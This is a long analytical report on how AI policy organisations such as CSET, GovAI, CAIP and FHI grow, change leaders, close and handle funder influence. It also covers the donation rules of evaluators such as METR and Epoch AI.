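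The next step is to produce work that someone in government uses. In CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), Helen Toner, who helped found CSET and now leads it, points to an early paper on why AI chips matter, published, she notes, a year before chip shortages became front-page news. CSET says that by August 2021 it had published more than 120 reports, and that the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the National Security Commission on AI had cited its research. Former staff had gone to the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress.

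Citations overstate how much research is used. Matheny was a member of the commission that cited CSET, so the commission's staff would have known about CSET's work regardless of its quality. Hiring is somewhat better evidence, because a security official who hires a CSET analyst is paying for the analyst's judgement, though CSET then has to replace the analyst.

The Institute for Progress argued that nobody knew which ways of giving out research money worked best. In 2023, less than two years after the think tank launched, the National Science Foundation announced a partnership with it to run experiments on how the agency funds research. The Ada Lovelace Institute took longer to reach a comparable agreement. It published a quick review of the evidence on contact-tracing apps in April 2020, and in 2022 the National Health Service in England agreed to try the institute's method for judging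 the effects of medical AI before giving developers access to patients' scans.

Many groups never get this far because they write for other researchers and for donors, who praise the work and renew the grant. Murdick said CSET's funding let researchers choose important topics without having to produce short-term deliverables. That freedom suited CSET because its team included many former officials, who knew what their old colleagues needed. Recent graduates with the same freedom might spend three years on questions nobody in government is asking.

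### The first layer of managers

A founder with five employees can give each an hour a week and read every draft. With fifteen, these meetings take two working days a week, and the founder still has to raise money and meet officials. At this point, growth often stalls or the founder stops checking the work.

When GovAI relaunched, it had a core team of about nine people and was already advertising for a chief of staff to take over what it called "a range of crucial responsibilities", most of which the director handled. By 2025 it had an executive director, a chief of staff and separate directors for policy and research, talent, and operations. It also promoted a research manager, set up two research teams with their own leaders and created a people operations team.

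GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows what growth can cost. Full-time staff grew by about a third during the year, from around 30 to 40, while spending almost doubled. The two rates aren't comparable because the extra money paid for many more fellows and for fitting out a London office. But GovAI also named 11 new operations staff, including a lawyer, two hiring specialists and several assistants. It expects this team to support up to 30 more employees over the coming years.

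GovAI hired much of its management before it had the staff to manage. This is sensible if funding continues but expensive if it stops. GovAI's current team page lists at least 15 people in hiring, operations and executive support. Small groups that envy its size may not realise how many of its staff don't write papers.

The alternative is to hire researchers first and add managers once problems arise. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which studies legal questions about advanced AI, grew from 20 to 28 people in 2025 and planned to grow by another 50% in 2026, to 42, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). Even if nobody left, more than half of the staff at the end of 2026 would have been there for less than two years. LawAI has no shortage of applicants, as 6,089 people applied for one of its fellowships in 2025, up from 638 the year before. It is harder to find enough people who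 already know how the institute works and can teach the rest.

Promoting the best researcher to manager is sometimes a mistake, because the new manager writes less, may dislike the job and may not be good at it. GovAI avoided this in some cases by hiring from outside. Its director of operations had been chief operating officer at Rethink Priorities, so GovAI relied partly on experience gained at another organisation in the field.

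### When the founder leaves

Open Philanthropy warned in 2019 that it "would need to reconsider" its support for CSET if Matheny left. He left after about two years, in early 2021, to work on technology and national security at the White House, and Murdick took over CSET. Matheny has since become head of RAND.

The funder evidently reconsidered and was satisfied. That August it added $38.9 million over three years by its own figures, or $42 million by CSET's. With an earlier top-up of $8 million, its total came to about $102 million. The change of leadership had been easier because Murdick was already at CSET as director of data science, and because the first grant still had almost three years to run, so he didn't have to raise money in his first months. It also helped that Matheny was leaving for exactly the sort of post CSET hoped its people would get, which is a much better reason to give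 a donor than a quarrel or a collapse.

Murdick led CSET for nearly five years (CSET, 2025). Toner, another founding member, replaced him as interim executive director in September 2025 (CSET, *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, 2025). She used the change to review the centre's strategy, and that autumn CSET gained a new director of analysis and its first advisory board, with six members. She still had the interim title when she testified to a Senate committee in April 2026. Interim leaders can find it hard to hire senior people or make commitments to donors, since both groups want to know who will be in charge next year.

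Unlike Murdick, Toner also faced the end of the big grants, which were due to run only until 2025. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor to have given more than $10 million. The 2025 report lists 13 donors who gave that year, two of them more than $1 million. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is not listed under either name, though its earlier grants may still have been paying for some of the work. Other donors give much less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* describes a one-year grant of $275,000 in October 2024, a fortieth of what the founding grant had provided per year. A very large first grant lets an organisation postpone the search for other donors, which then falls to whoever is in charge when the grant runs out.

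GovAI's change of leader was also early and internal. Garfinkel, who had been involved since the Yale group, took over and has led GovAI since. When Watney left the Institute for Progress for Coefficient in 2026, Stapp, who had run the institute with him from the start, stayed. Having two founders makes it easier for an organisation to lose one, because donors and staff already know the other. But the two may disagree, with nobody having the authority to decide.

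Carly Kind left as director of the Ada Lovelace Institute to become Australia's privacy commissioner in early 2024. Francine Bennett filled in until Gaia Marcus became the permanent director later that year. An endowed foundation had set up the institute, so its survival didn't depend on an individual founder. Because the institute never depended much on one person, it was slow to start but changed directors easily.

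The four original leaders left because a government, an AI company, a funder and a regulator wanted their skills, not because the organisation was failing. Boards should expect such departures and can prepare fairly easily by keeping at least one colleague who could take over, introducing that person to the main donors, and trying to hold a year of funding in reserve. The Heritage Foundation waited 36 years to replace Feulner and then had to bring him back, which suggests that delaying succession doesn't help.

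### Why founders are harder to find than employees

The founder of a new AI policy organisation needs policy judgement and the ability to raise money and manage people, all in the first year, because unlike an employee, they have no colleagues to rely on for the skills they lack. Each of these skills is fairly common among experienced people in Washington or Brussels, but few have all three, and those who do are usually running something already.

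Even generous guesses produce a small number of potential founders. In a hypothetical field of 500 specialists, 100 might have enough judgement to lead an organisation. If a third of them could raise money, and a third of those could also manage a team, about 11 people would qualify. If a quarter of those would leave their present job, the field would have about three founders. These abilities probably go together somewhat, so the true number would be higher, but it would have to be several times higher for founders not to be scarce.

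The last step in this calculation, whether candidates are willing, gets too little attention. A policy manager at an AI company may give up unvested shares and $100,000 a year in salary. A senior civil servant gives up a pension and a secure post they may not be able to return to. Both get a grant that may last only a year, and if it isn't renewed they must dismiss people they recruited. If a funder could raise the share of candidates who are willing from one in four to one in two, for example by guaranteeing founders' salaries for two years, it would double the supply of founders without training anybody. At $200,000 a year, the guarantee would cost at most $400,000 per founder, and less if the organisation's ordinary grants covered the salary.

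Some people do take the risk of starting an organisation. Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher at OpenAI, left in late 2024 and launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute in January 2026 to promote independent audits of AI companies. By then it had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million. Brundage had published on AI policy for years and knew most of the likely donors, so his experience is better evidence of how well-known founders fare than of how others do.

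The evidence that founders are scarce comes mostly from funders, who see the applicants but publish little about those they turn down. As with employers' complaints about hiring, part of the shortage may come from funders asking for too much, such as another Matheny. A milder explanation is that many capable people don't want to start an organisation but would gladly join one if somebody else committed first. If so, introducing these people to each other would help more than searching for rare individuals, and two or three of them could divide the founder's job, as Watney and Stapp did.

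### Incubators and funders that recruit founders

Incubators try to produce founders. The best-known one in the charity world is Ambitious Impact, a London organisation formerly called Charity Entrepreneurship. Its researchers choose promising ideas, mostly in global health and animal welfare, before any founder is involved. It then selects people for a course of about two months, pairs them up and helps them win a first grant. It has started around fifty charities since 2018. By its own account, roughly two in five do very well, about as many carry on with modest results, and one in five closes.

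The incubator's record is good, though it is judging its own graduates, and its approach may not work as well in AI policy. Researchers can work out from published trials that a country needs a programme against lead paint, and then recruit someone to run it. In policy, a plan depends more on who founds the organisation. Someone without Matheny's standing in the security agencies couldn't carry out his plan to advise them, and two months of training wouldn't provide that standing.

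Catalyze Impact's London programme in the winter of 2024 to 2025 produced 11 new AI safety organisations, most of them technical. A technical group can show its worth within a few months by building a working tool. It is too early to say how many of the 11 will last, and survival is a weak test of quality because a mediocre organisation with a loyal donor can survive for a long time.

Funders have incubated policy groups directly. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support* describes CSET as "incubated" by the January 2019 grant. Good Ventures is the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. In this sense, the funder's record includes what Toner calls the world's largest organisation working on AI policy, and one very large success can make up for many failures. Coefficient's current search for founders, which uses scouts and referral bounties,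 is too new to have comparable results.

Existing organisations may be the most productive incubators of new ones. Rethink Priorities' AI governance team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which now has millions of dollars in general support of its own. Rethink Priorities also sponsored Epoch AI for its first years. GovAI grew inside an Oxford institute, and its fellows have started other groups. The people involved had a salary and colleagues while they found out whether the idea worked, and funders could watch them manage a small team before trusting them with a large one. Nobody seems to have compared how such spin-outs perform with how organisations that began independently do. The comparison would be useful, and there are few enough cases that one researcher could do it in a few months.

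### A new organisation or a bigger one?

A funder with $5 million for AI policy can often choose between backing a founder and enlarging an existing think tank. Enlarging looks cheaper because every organisation needs accounts, an audit, insurance, legal advice, an office manager and a director who spends half the week on non-policy work. If this overhead costs $400,000 a year for a group with five researchers, six such groups would spend $2.4 million a year. If one think tank with 30 researchers could cover the same needs for $1.2 million, the saving would pay for six more analysts at $200,000 each.

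The real saving may be smaller, because large organisations need kinds of support that small ones do without, such as a hiring team and executive assistants. GovAI's 11 operations hires illustrate this. A five-person group can manage with a part-time bookkeeper and a founder who handles correspondence.

The shortage of managers is a stronger reason to expand existing organisations. Six new think tanks need six leaders, and the field already has too few. If all six also want an expert on export controls and only three are available, they will raise salaries, take staff from older organisations, or hire weaker candidates. A larger organisation can share one expert across several projects. An established think tank can also start new work immediately. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology opened two new centres, one on cybersecurity and one on technology and strategic stability,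 whose staff could use its existing board, reputation and charitable status.

Defenders of new organisations reply that older ones don't grow fast enough to hire the people available. If talented applicants would otherwise do something unrelated to AI, a new group that employs them does the field little harm even if it fails, because its staff can look for work elsewhere with two more years of experience. This argument is good for junior staff, who are plentiful, but weaker for a research director hired away from an older organisation, who was already doing useful work.

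New organisations can also adapt more quickly. An established think tank has commitments to donors, a house view and senior people whose projects must come first. Garfinkel reported that leaving Oxford gave GovAI more flexibility in hiring, fundraising, operations and programme design, and its later growth supports his account. Such flexibility may be worth more than saving money on an audit in a field where the important question changes every year or so.

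The best argument for having many organisations is that any one of them may be wrong. If a think tank has a 30% chance of misreading what Congress will accept, three think tanks with independent judgement would all misread it less than 3% of the time. Think tanks are seldom that independent. Toner sits on GovAI's board while leading CSET, Open Philanthropy largely funded the growth of both organisations, and people move between them and related groups. Open Philanthropy has called heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk". Groups that share donors, alumni and social circles tend to make the same mistakes, so a funder that wants variety would do better to look for a founder it partly disagrees with than to fund another group of people it already knows.

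Whether to enlarge an existing organisation or start a new one should depend on what the field lacks. If an existing group already does the needed work well and its managers have time to spare, enlarging it is usually better. A new organisation makes sense when existing ones couldn't do the work at any size. For example, CSET doesn't lobby for specific actions, according to its funding policy, so no grant would turn it into an advocate for a bill. Similarly, a think tank with a progressive reputation would find it hard to win over conservative state legislators by opening a new department for them.

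A compromise is to start the work as a separate team inside an existing organisation and let it leave if it succeeds. The team gets payroll and supervision immediately, and the host finds out whether the person running the team can lead. The two sides should agree at the start on who will keep the staff, the name and the unspent grants, because this is much harder to negotiate once the team has become valuable.

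## Why do some AI policy organisations close?

Two well-known AI policy organisations closed for nearly opposite reasons. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a Washington advocacy group, ran out of money in 2025. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, closed in 2024 with much of its largest grant unspent, after the university faculty it belonged to had stopped it from hiring.

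### Two years in Washington

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. In its launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, it promised to turn policy ideas into bill text and to tell officials openly that it feared human extinction. Thomas Larsen was chief executive. Jason Green-Lowe, a former product-safety litigator, joined as legislative director and later took over.

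In May 2025 Green-Lowe published an appeal for donations, which is also the fullest record of CAIP's work. CAIP had averaged about six full-time staff, held 406 meetings with congressional offices and run 20 events. Its main product was a model bill, first published in April 2024. The bill would require private audits of the most advanced AI systems and create a small government office that could block a release if an audit looked inadequate. A year later, CAIP revised the bill to rely more on auditors and less on officials, to make it easier for Republicans to support.

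Three congressional offices accepted CAIP's edits to their bills, though none of those bills passed. CAIP was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check who is buying it.

In about a year, the main problem for CAIP's director, Green-Lowe, changed from finding staff to paying them. Money was easy to raise in 2024, when several donors wrote six-figure cheques after half an hour on Zoom. Green-Lowe estimated that finding and recruiting an employee took him about 80 hours, while raising the money for that person's annual salary took about one. He hired suitable people as fast as he could find them, and by January 2025 CAIP had ten staff and needed $1.6 million a year to keep them. Then its income fell by more than half. By May it had $150,000 in the bank and was spending $133,000 a month.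 Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that CAIP had shut by early June for lack of funding.

### Hiring mistakes and eight refusals

CAIP's defenders admit that it made mistakes. A former member of its policy team wrote after the closure that several people considered hiring too quickly its biggest mistake. Some employees didn't suit their jobs, and the group lacked technical expertise. Restructuring fixed only some of these problems. Staff also disagreed about how to pursue the mission, and two members of the founding team left early. The writer had set out to blame funders' dislike of advocacy, but ended up giving more weight to CAIP's own errors.

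Insecure funding probably contributed to those errors. Green-Lowe argues that an organisation with six months of funding and one or two posts to fill can't justify spending dozens of hours on a better hiring process. When CAIP tried offering lower salaries in 2024, the applicants tended to have "serious and obvious problems". A young group may hire hastily because its future is uncertain, and donors may later hold the poor hires against it. But CAIP could have hired more slowly in 2024, when its donors were generous.

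In 2025, eight funders that CAIP had approached, including Open Philanthropy, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund, gave it nothing. According to Green-Lowe, they preferred other grants, no longer thought politics was an effective route to AI safety, or had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't worth funding. He believes they read far too much into Larsen's loss of interest in the project, which he attributes mostly to private reasons. Donors eventually told him that other groups were more cost-effective, but didn't say which results those groups achieved for less money.

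That comparison is hard to make. At its later cost per employee, CAIP would have spent roughly $4,500 per congressional meeting, assuming its other work had no value. Whether a meeting was worth that much depends on whether it changed a committee lawyer's draft or only left a junior aide with notes they forgot.

Funders have said little in public about CAIP, and Green-Lowe wrote in his appeal that none of those that refused had given him a specific criticism of its work. Sceptics of advocacy worry more generally that a clumsy group could use up the little time congressional staff have for AI, turn the subject into a partisan fight, or help pass a bad law that Congress never repeals. CAIP's former colleague replied that Congressman Bill Foster went to other AI safety events after visiting CAIP's demonstration day, so one group's meetings may make it easier for other groups to engage members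 of Congress. One congressman is weak evidence, but the sceptics haven't offered an example of CAIP doing damage either. Nobody who discussed the closure with the former colleague thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

A private donor complained instead that CAIP had been slow to tell the public about its work. Green-Lowe conceded that CAIP should perhaps have posted earlier on the forums where small donors read about AI safety. He also pointed out that he had sent this donor a 15-page estimate of CAIP's impact and that the group published a weekly newsletter.

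The meaning of the eight refusals depends on how the funders decided. If each had an independent 30% chance of saying yes, all eight would refuse only about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). With a 10% chance each, that rises to 43%. So either CAIP never had much chance with these funders, or their decisions weren't independent. The remarks about third parties suggest that the funders were at least partly relying on one another's opinions. Those opinions may have been right, but an applicant whose eight potential donors ask the same few people for a reference is little more secure than one with two or three potential donors.

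### The end of the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project within Oxford's philosophy faculty. It studied the long-term prospects of humanity, including threats from AI and engineered diseases. The main account of its end is by a senior researcher there. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, warns readers that his history is neither complete nor unbiased. He gives this sequence of events:

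- **2017 and 2018:** Open Philanthropy made grants of £1.6 million and £13.3 million. The donation behind the second was then the largest in the faculty's history. FHI grew to about 40 staff.
- **2020:** the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising.
- **2021:** the AI governance team, by then FHI's largest, left to become the nonprofit GovAI.
- **2022:** FHI lost the ability to update its own website.
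- **Late 2023:** the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts.
- **16 April 2024:** the institute closed.

A hiring freeze was especially dangerous for FHI because its staff turned over quickly, so a freeze could empty the institute without anyone deciding to close it. The university makes dismissal very difficult, so FHI offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30% of them. If all 40 staff had such contracts and the faculty let FHI extend them at the usual rate, about 12 people would remain after three years without new recruits.

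Oxford has said little in public about its reasons for closing the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". An FHI administrator once counted 308 emails needed to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. FHI also found it nearly impossible to hire senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty, a serious handicap for a centre working on pandemics and machine learning.

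The faculty presumably had complaints too. Its staff had to answer many of those 308 emails, and philosophy departments don't normally run recruitment for a fast-growing team of biologists and computer scientists. Sandberg accepts that FHI neglected university politics, made serious missteps in communicating with other parts of Oxford, and kept its informal structure for too long as it grew.

A former administrator who dealt with the faculty for four years thinks Bostrom's poor management of that relationship was the main cause of the closure. Another former colleague with similar experience divides the blame differently. Both agree that a few administrators kept FHI running by working punishing hours. The administrator thinks the institute should have fixed the problem early, while the faculty was still friendly enough to help, instead of praising this effort. Without the faculty's own account,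 outsiders cannot tell how far it was overstretched, exasperated or opposed to the institute's work.

### Who controls the money

A larger reserve might have given CAIP a chance to survive. A reserve of $800,000, or six months of spending, would have kept all ten staff employed until the end of October. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that also makes grants, was due to announce its grant decisions in June, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to pay its grants in September or October.

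A smaller team would also have kept CAIP open longer. If CAIP had employed six people from January at the same average cost, it would have spent about $80,000 a month and had roughly $360,000 left in May, enough to last until mid-September. Green-Lowe thought a smaller team would fail politically, because CAIP had tried doing without some of these roles and congressional offices had asked whom it represented. He may be right, but CAIP would still have had more options if it had been open in September, even with less influence.

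A board can prevent this kind of squeeze with a simple rule, such as making no new hire until the organisation has six months of the enlarged team's costs in the bank. Under that rule, CAIP would have needed $800,000 before hiring its tenth employee, and donors who believe that Congress may act soon don't like to see their money sit unspent. Still, a board would have had good reason to insist on the rule in 2024, because donors who give after a half-hour call can stop giving just as suddenly.

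FHI had far larger reserves, £10 million or more in 2020 by one estimate, but it still closed. The institute was part of the university, so it had no trustees of its own who could move the staff and grants elsewhere.

The Future of Humanity Institute also depended heavily on one donor. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given it more than $20 million, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given nearly $250,000, according to EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*. A second large donor would have made no difference while the faculty was blocking fundraising and hiring. Before paying, a funder giving £13.3 million to a university centre could better protect its grant by asking the host to commit enough administrators to the project and to let unspent money follow the team if it leaves.

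### Where the people and their knowledge went

Much of FHI's work survived because people left before it closed. Its former governance team, now GovAI, is still growing. In November GovAI (2026) announced a permanent office in Washington and plans to expand its American policy research team from five people to dozens. Jade Leung, a member of the original governance team, later joined Britain's AI Security Institute. Bostrom works at a new organisation, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative. But successful alumni are easy to find, and Sandberg gives no figures for how many of the junior researchers stayed in the field.

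Nobody seems to have published such figures for CAIP either. Larsen, who had left earlier, later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how advanced AI might develop. Green-Lowe counted about 56 full-time advocates in the United States besides his ten colleagues. The field would have lost about 15% of its advocates if all ten had left it, and none if they all took similar jobs elsewhere. Before CAIP closed, staff compiled internal documents for anyone who wants to start a successor. Such documents can include draft bills and lists of committee staff, but they can't pass on an aide's willingness to take a lobbyist's call, which depends on the individual lobbyist and fades within a year or two.

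CAIP's timing was unlucky. Green-Lowe thought that advocates had wasted an opportunity in spring 2023 because they had no concrete bill to offer when Congress was alarmed about AI. He wanted CAIP to be ready for the next opportunity, which came about a year after the group closed. The three main proposals now before Congress would let the government block dangerous models, and two of them rely on private verifiers, much as CAIP's model bill did. There is no evidence that their drafters used CAIP's text, and others had similar ideas. But with two years of contacts and a bill already written, CAIP would have been much more useful to Congress in 2026 than in 2024, but its donors had stopped funding it by then.

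### Closing on purpose

Closure isn't always a loss. If experienced lobbyists can't get money for one group, they may do more good filling vacancies at another that officials already trust. Bostrom has written that FHI had basically served its purpose, since many other organisations now support the work it was set up to do. Sandberg would have liked it to continue, but takes some comfort that it didn't outlive its usefulness. Founders have an obvious reason to see a closure this way, so a better test is whether the staff find work at least as valuable and whether somebody continues the useful parts of the work.

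Some organisations plan for this. The board of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, decided to move its work on advanced AI into a new foundation called Arq, led by Max Reddel. Arq will be financially and operationally independent, and the centre will keep its other programmes, according to *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*. The Long-Term Future Fund, one of the eight funders that gave CAIP nothing, is also closing. According to *Closing the LTFF*, few other funders supported AI safety when the fund started in 2017, but several do now, so the fund is spending its remaining money and passing some of it to a new AI fund.

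A merger can rescue work that has official backing but is run by a weak organisation. The Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments, struggled with its structure, budget and mission, and in 2024 it joined the OECD, an intergovernmental body with a much steadier income. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) predicted that the move would solve all three problems. CAIP had no such partner, and an ordinary charity would have struggled to take over a group that mainly lobbied.

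CAIP and FHI are the best-documented closures because the people involved wrote about them at length, and nearly all of them wanted their organisation to survive. Most small groups close with much less explanation. When Arkose, which recruited experienced engineers into technical AI safety research, announced its closure, one reader of *Arkose is closing* accepted that funders can't explain every rejection but regretted that outsiders learned so little. Funders could fix some of this by offering a closing group a few thousand dollars to write an honest history, and adding a page of their own reasons if the group agrees. The next founder would learn more from five or six such histories than from another long defence of either CAIP or FHI.

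## Can policy organisations stay independent of their funders?

An organisation that would close if one funder left has a strong reason to keep that funder happy. Donors can influence policy work by giving orders or by funding only people who already agree with them. Staff may avoid conclusions that could cost them a grant. An organisation may also hire so heavily from its donors' social circle that nobody thinks to disagree.

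### Four kinds of influence

Funders' orders are the easiest kind of influence to prove because they are often recorded in emails or contracts, but even a case with leaked emails can end in dispute. In 2017 New America, a Washington think tank, pushed out Barry Lynn and his team of about ten people, who studied monopolies. Two months earlier, Lynn had praised a European fine against Google. New America had received more than $21 million from Google, from Eric Schmidt, who chaired Google's parent company, and from Schmidt's family foundation. The New York Times reported that Schmidt had complained about Lynn's statement. New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, denied that Google had influenced the decision and blamed Lynn's conduct towards colleagues.

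Contracts can also limit what an organisation tells the public. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to build FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for testing models. The contract barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's funding until around the time OpenAI announced a record score on FrontierMath in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch later said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

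Funders can shape a debate by choosing whom to fund, even if they never tell grantees what to write. If ten think tanks want binding limits on AI companies and ten prefer voluntary standards, a donor could fund two from the first group and eight from the second. Then 80% of its grantees would argue for voluntary standards, and all ten directors could truthfully say that nobody told them what to write. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* One refusal isn't enough to establish that motive, since Coefficient turns down most applicants. Coefficient's long-standing preference for funding research over lobbying is better evidence that selection shapes the field,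 whatever the motive.

Self-censorship is the hardest of the four to detect. An analyst can drop a paper that would annoy the main donor without leaving any evidence, and may sincerely have decided that the topic was dull. Some people in AI policy have claimed that groups avoid working with conservatives for fear of losing money from Good Ventures, Coefficient's main backer. The Horizon fellowship is a counterexample. It has placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Researchers could anonymously survey policy staff about whether they have softened or dropped any work because of a donor, but nobody seems to have done so in this field.

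Many funders and staff in AI safety come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which ways of helping others do the most good, but it is hard to measure how this shared social circle affects their conclusions. The movement's *Opportunities Board* has advertised both grantmaking jobs at Coefficient and the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one of the movement's conferences in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, previously worked at CSET, another Open Philanthropy grantee, whose founder once sat on Horizon's advisory board. But Horizon also recruits through university careers offices, such as the one at Rutgers, and some of its fellows have published essays against the movement's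 more apocalyptic arguments.

### Donor-funded staff in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was then leading the Senate's work on AI with Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had such a fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require AI developers to have a licence. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Federal law allows nonprofits to pay for such placements.

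Critics of the programme cited by Politico made two complaints. One was that the fellows' network would draw Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would bind companies now. The other was that the programme's funder, Open Philanthropy, had ties to those companies. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, had invested in Anthropic.

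Open Philanthropy's website lists the $2,869,940 grant that funded the first class of fellows, so Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert is too strong. But a voter who called a senator's office would have had no easy way to learn who paid the aide who answered.

Zwetsloot replied in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he had run the programme independently from the start. He said that Horizon took no policy positions, left the fellows' work to them and their host offices, and would turn away donors who seemed to want particular policy outcomes. He added that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of their former employers because of what they saw there.

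Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered the charge that its favoured rules would help the big companies by arguing that licensing only the most advanced models would put the costs on rich developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and so help smaller rivals. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought limits on who may work on risky AI would protect the leading companies. Readers on a forum for effective altruists discussed this exchange in *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*. Several thought the coverage unfair, but one accepted that the funder's investments, board seats and family ties were reasonable grounds for concern.

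Horizon had already become a separate nonprofit, and it found more donors and kept growing after the criticism. In November 2025, the Washington Examiner returned to the subject and found two fellows whose profiles mentioned work on export controls, which many effective altruists support. Both had received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had hosted a fellow and later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office didn't say whether the fellow had worked on the bill.

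The coverage shows that a private funder helped decide which expertise was available to busy legislators, but not that a donor dictated a bill. Banks had his own reasons to restrict chip exports to China, as did many Republicans who never hosted a fellow. It is very hard to tell how much difference the funder made.

### The same test for company money

In 2023 the scientific society AAAS placed six AI specialists as fellows in Senate offices, including Schumer's. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the money, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*, which summarised a Politico report. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI, proposed the idea to the head of AAAS over dinner in July, and AAAS decided within weeks to go ahead. Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative.

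| | Horizon's first fellows | AAAS's AI fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Main donors | Open Philanthropy | five technology companies (about 35%), foundations, nonprofits and individuals |
| Donors' stake in the rules | strong views on AI risk, and ties to OpenAI and Anthropic | would have to obey them |
| Donors' say over the fellows | none, according to Horizon | none over hiring or placement, according to AAAS |

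Neither account includes evidence that donors gave fellows orders. The companies had a more direct financial interest, while Open Philanthropy had more power over its programme because it paid for nearly everything at first. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to both arrangements as conflicts of interest. He is right to hold them to the same standard, though he went too far when he described Horizon's fellows as the AI industry's staffers.

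There is better evidence on how corporate gifts affect policy work in general. The economist Marianne Bertrand and colleagues studied comments on American federal regulations from 2003 to 2016. Soon after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than those of other nonprofits did. The companies may have been rewarding groups that already agreed with them, so the study can't fully establish that the gifts influenced what the nonprofits said. Even so, the comments officials received from companies and the nonprofits they funded were often less independent than they appeared.

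The same could happen with AI. As of April 2026, OpenAI was the only funder of the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, which campaigns for child-safety rules. A legislator who assumes a parents' coalition speaks only for parents would give its support for a bill too much weight. Nobody has repeated the Bertrand study for foundations such as Coefficient, although the method would work just as well.

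### When AI company staff pay the assessors

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many of its employees also plan to give. Some of the obvious recipients assess Anthropic's safety claims. In February 2026 the company revised its safety policy to recommend outside reviews by organisations with no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic and led the revision, has acknowledged that its staff "could be a major source of donations" for possible reviewers. Transformer expects groups that test models to benefit from this money and groups that want to stop AI development to get little.

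Transformer has its own conflict of interest, because Coefficient is the main funder of its publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The article disclosed this funding. Tarbell also pays the salaries of reporters in other newsrooms, so it needs rules on donations as much as the groups that study AI companies do.

| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Gifts from their staff | Other dependence |
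|---|---|---|---|
| METR | refuses it | refuses them from staff of frontier companies | free use of companies' models |
| Epoch AI | accepts it, including from Google | Transformer mentions no rule against them | contracts with companies and governments |
| Tarbell Center | refuses it from frontier developers | does not currently accept them | donors with strong views on AI risk |

METR, which tests whether advanced models could escape their developers' control, has tightened its rules on donations. According to its founder, Barnes, it was once open to gifts from AI company employees if these made up less than half of its funding and none came from senior staff. In March 2026 it told Transformer that it refused money from company executives and from people it worked with on major risk decisions. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out all donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of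 frontier AI companies.

This independence leaves METR with less money to compete with the companies for researchers. Barnes wrote that limited funds made hiring harder as the companies' salaries soared. The rule may also have a gap, because METR accepts money from pooled funds such as Longview's. An Anthropic employee could presumably give to a pooled fund without naming a recipient, and the fund's managers could then choose METR. That is safer than a direct gift, since the employee can't threaten to withdraw support from METR alone, but it still ties METR's income to Anthropic's share price.

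METR also depends on companies for access to their models, and acknowledges that it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of those models. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, so it had no right to publish what it found. A company that dislikes an evaluator's report can stop cooperating, even if it has never paid the evaluator.

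Epoch takes a more relaxed approach. Most of its income comes from grants and donations, but Epoch AI's *Support us* also lists Google and a British government department among the bodies that pay it. These payments are easier to defend when Epoch studies trends across the industry than when it ranks its customers' models.

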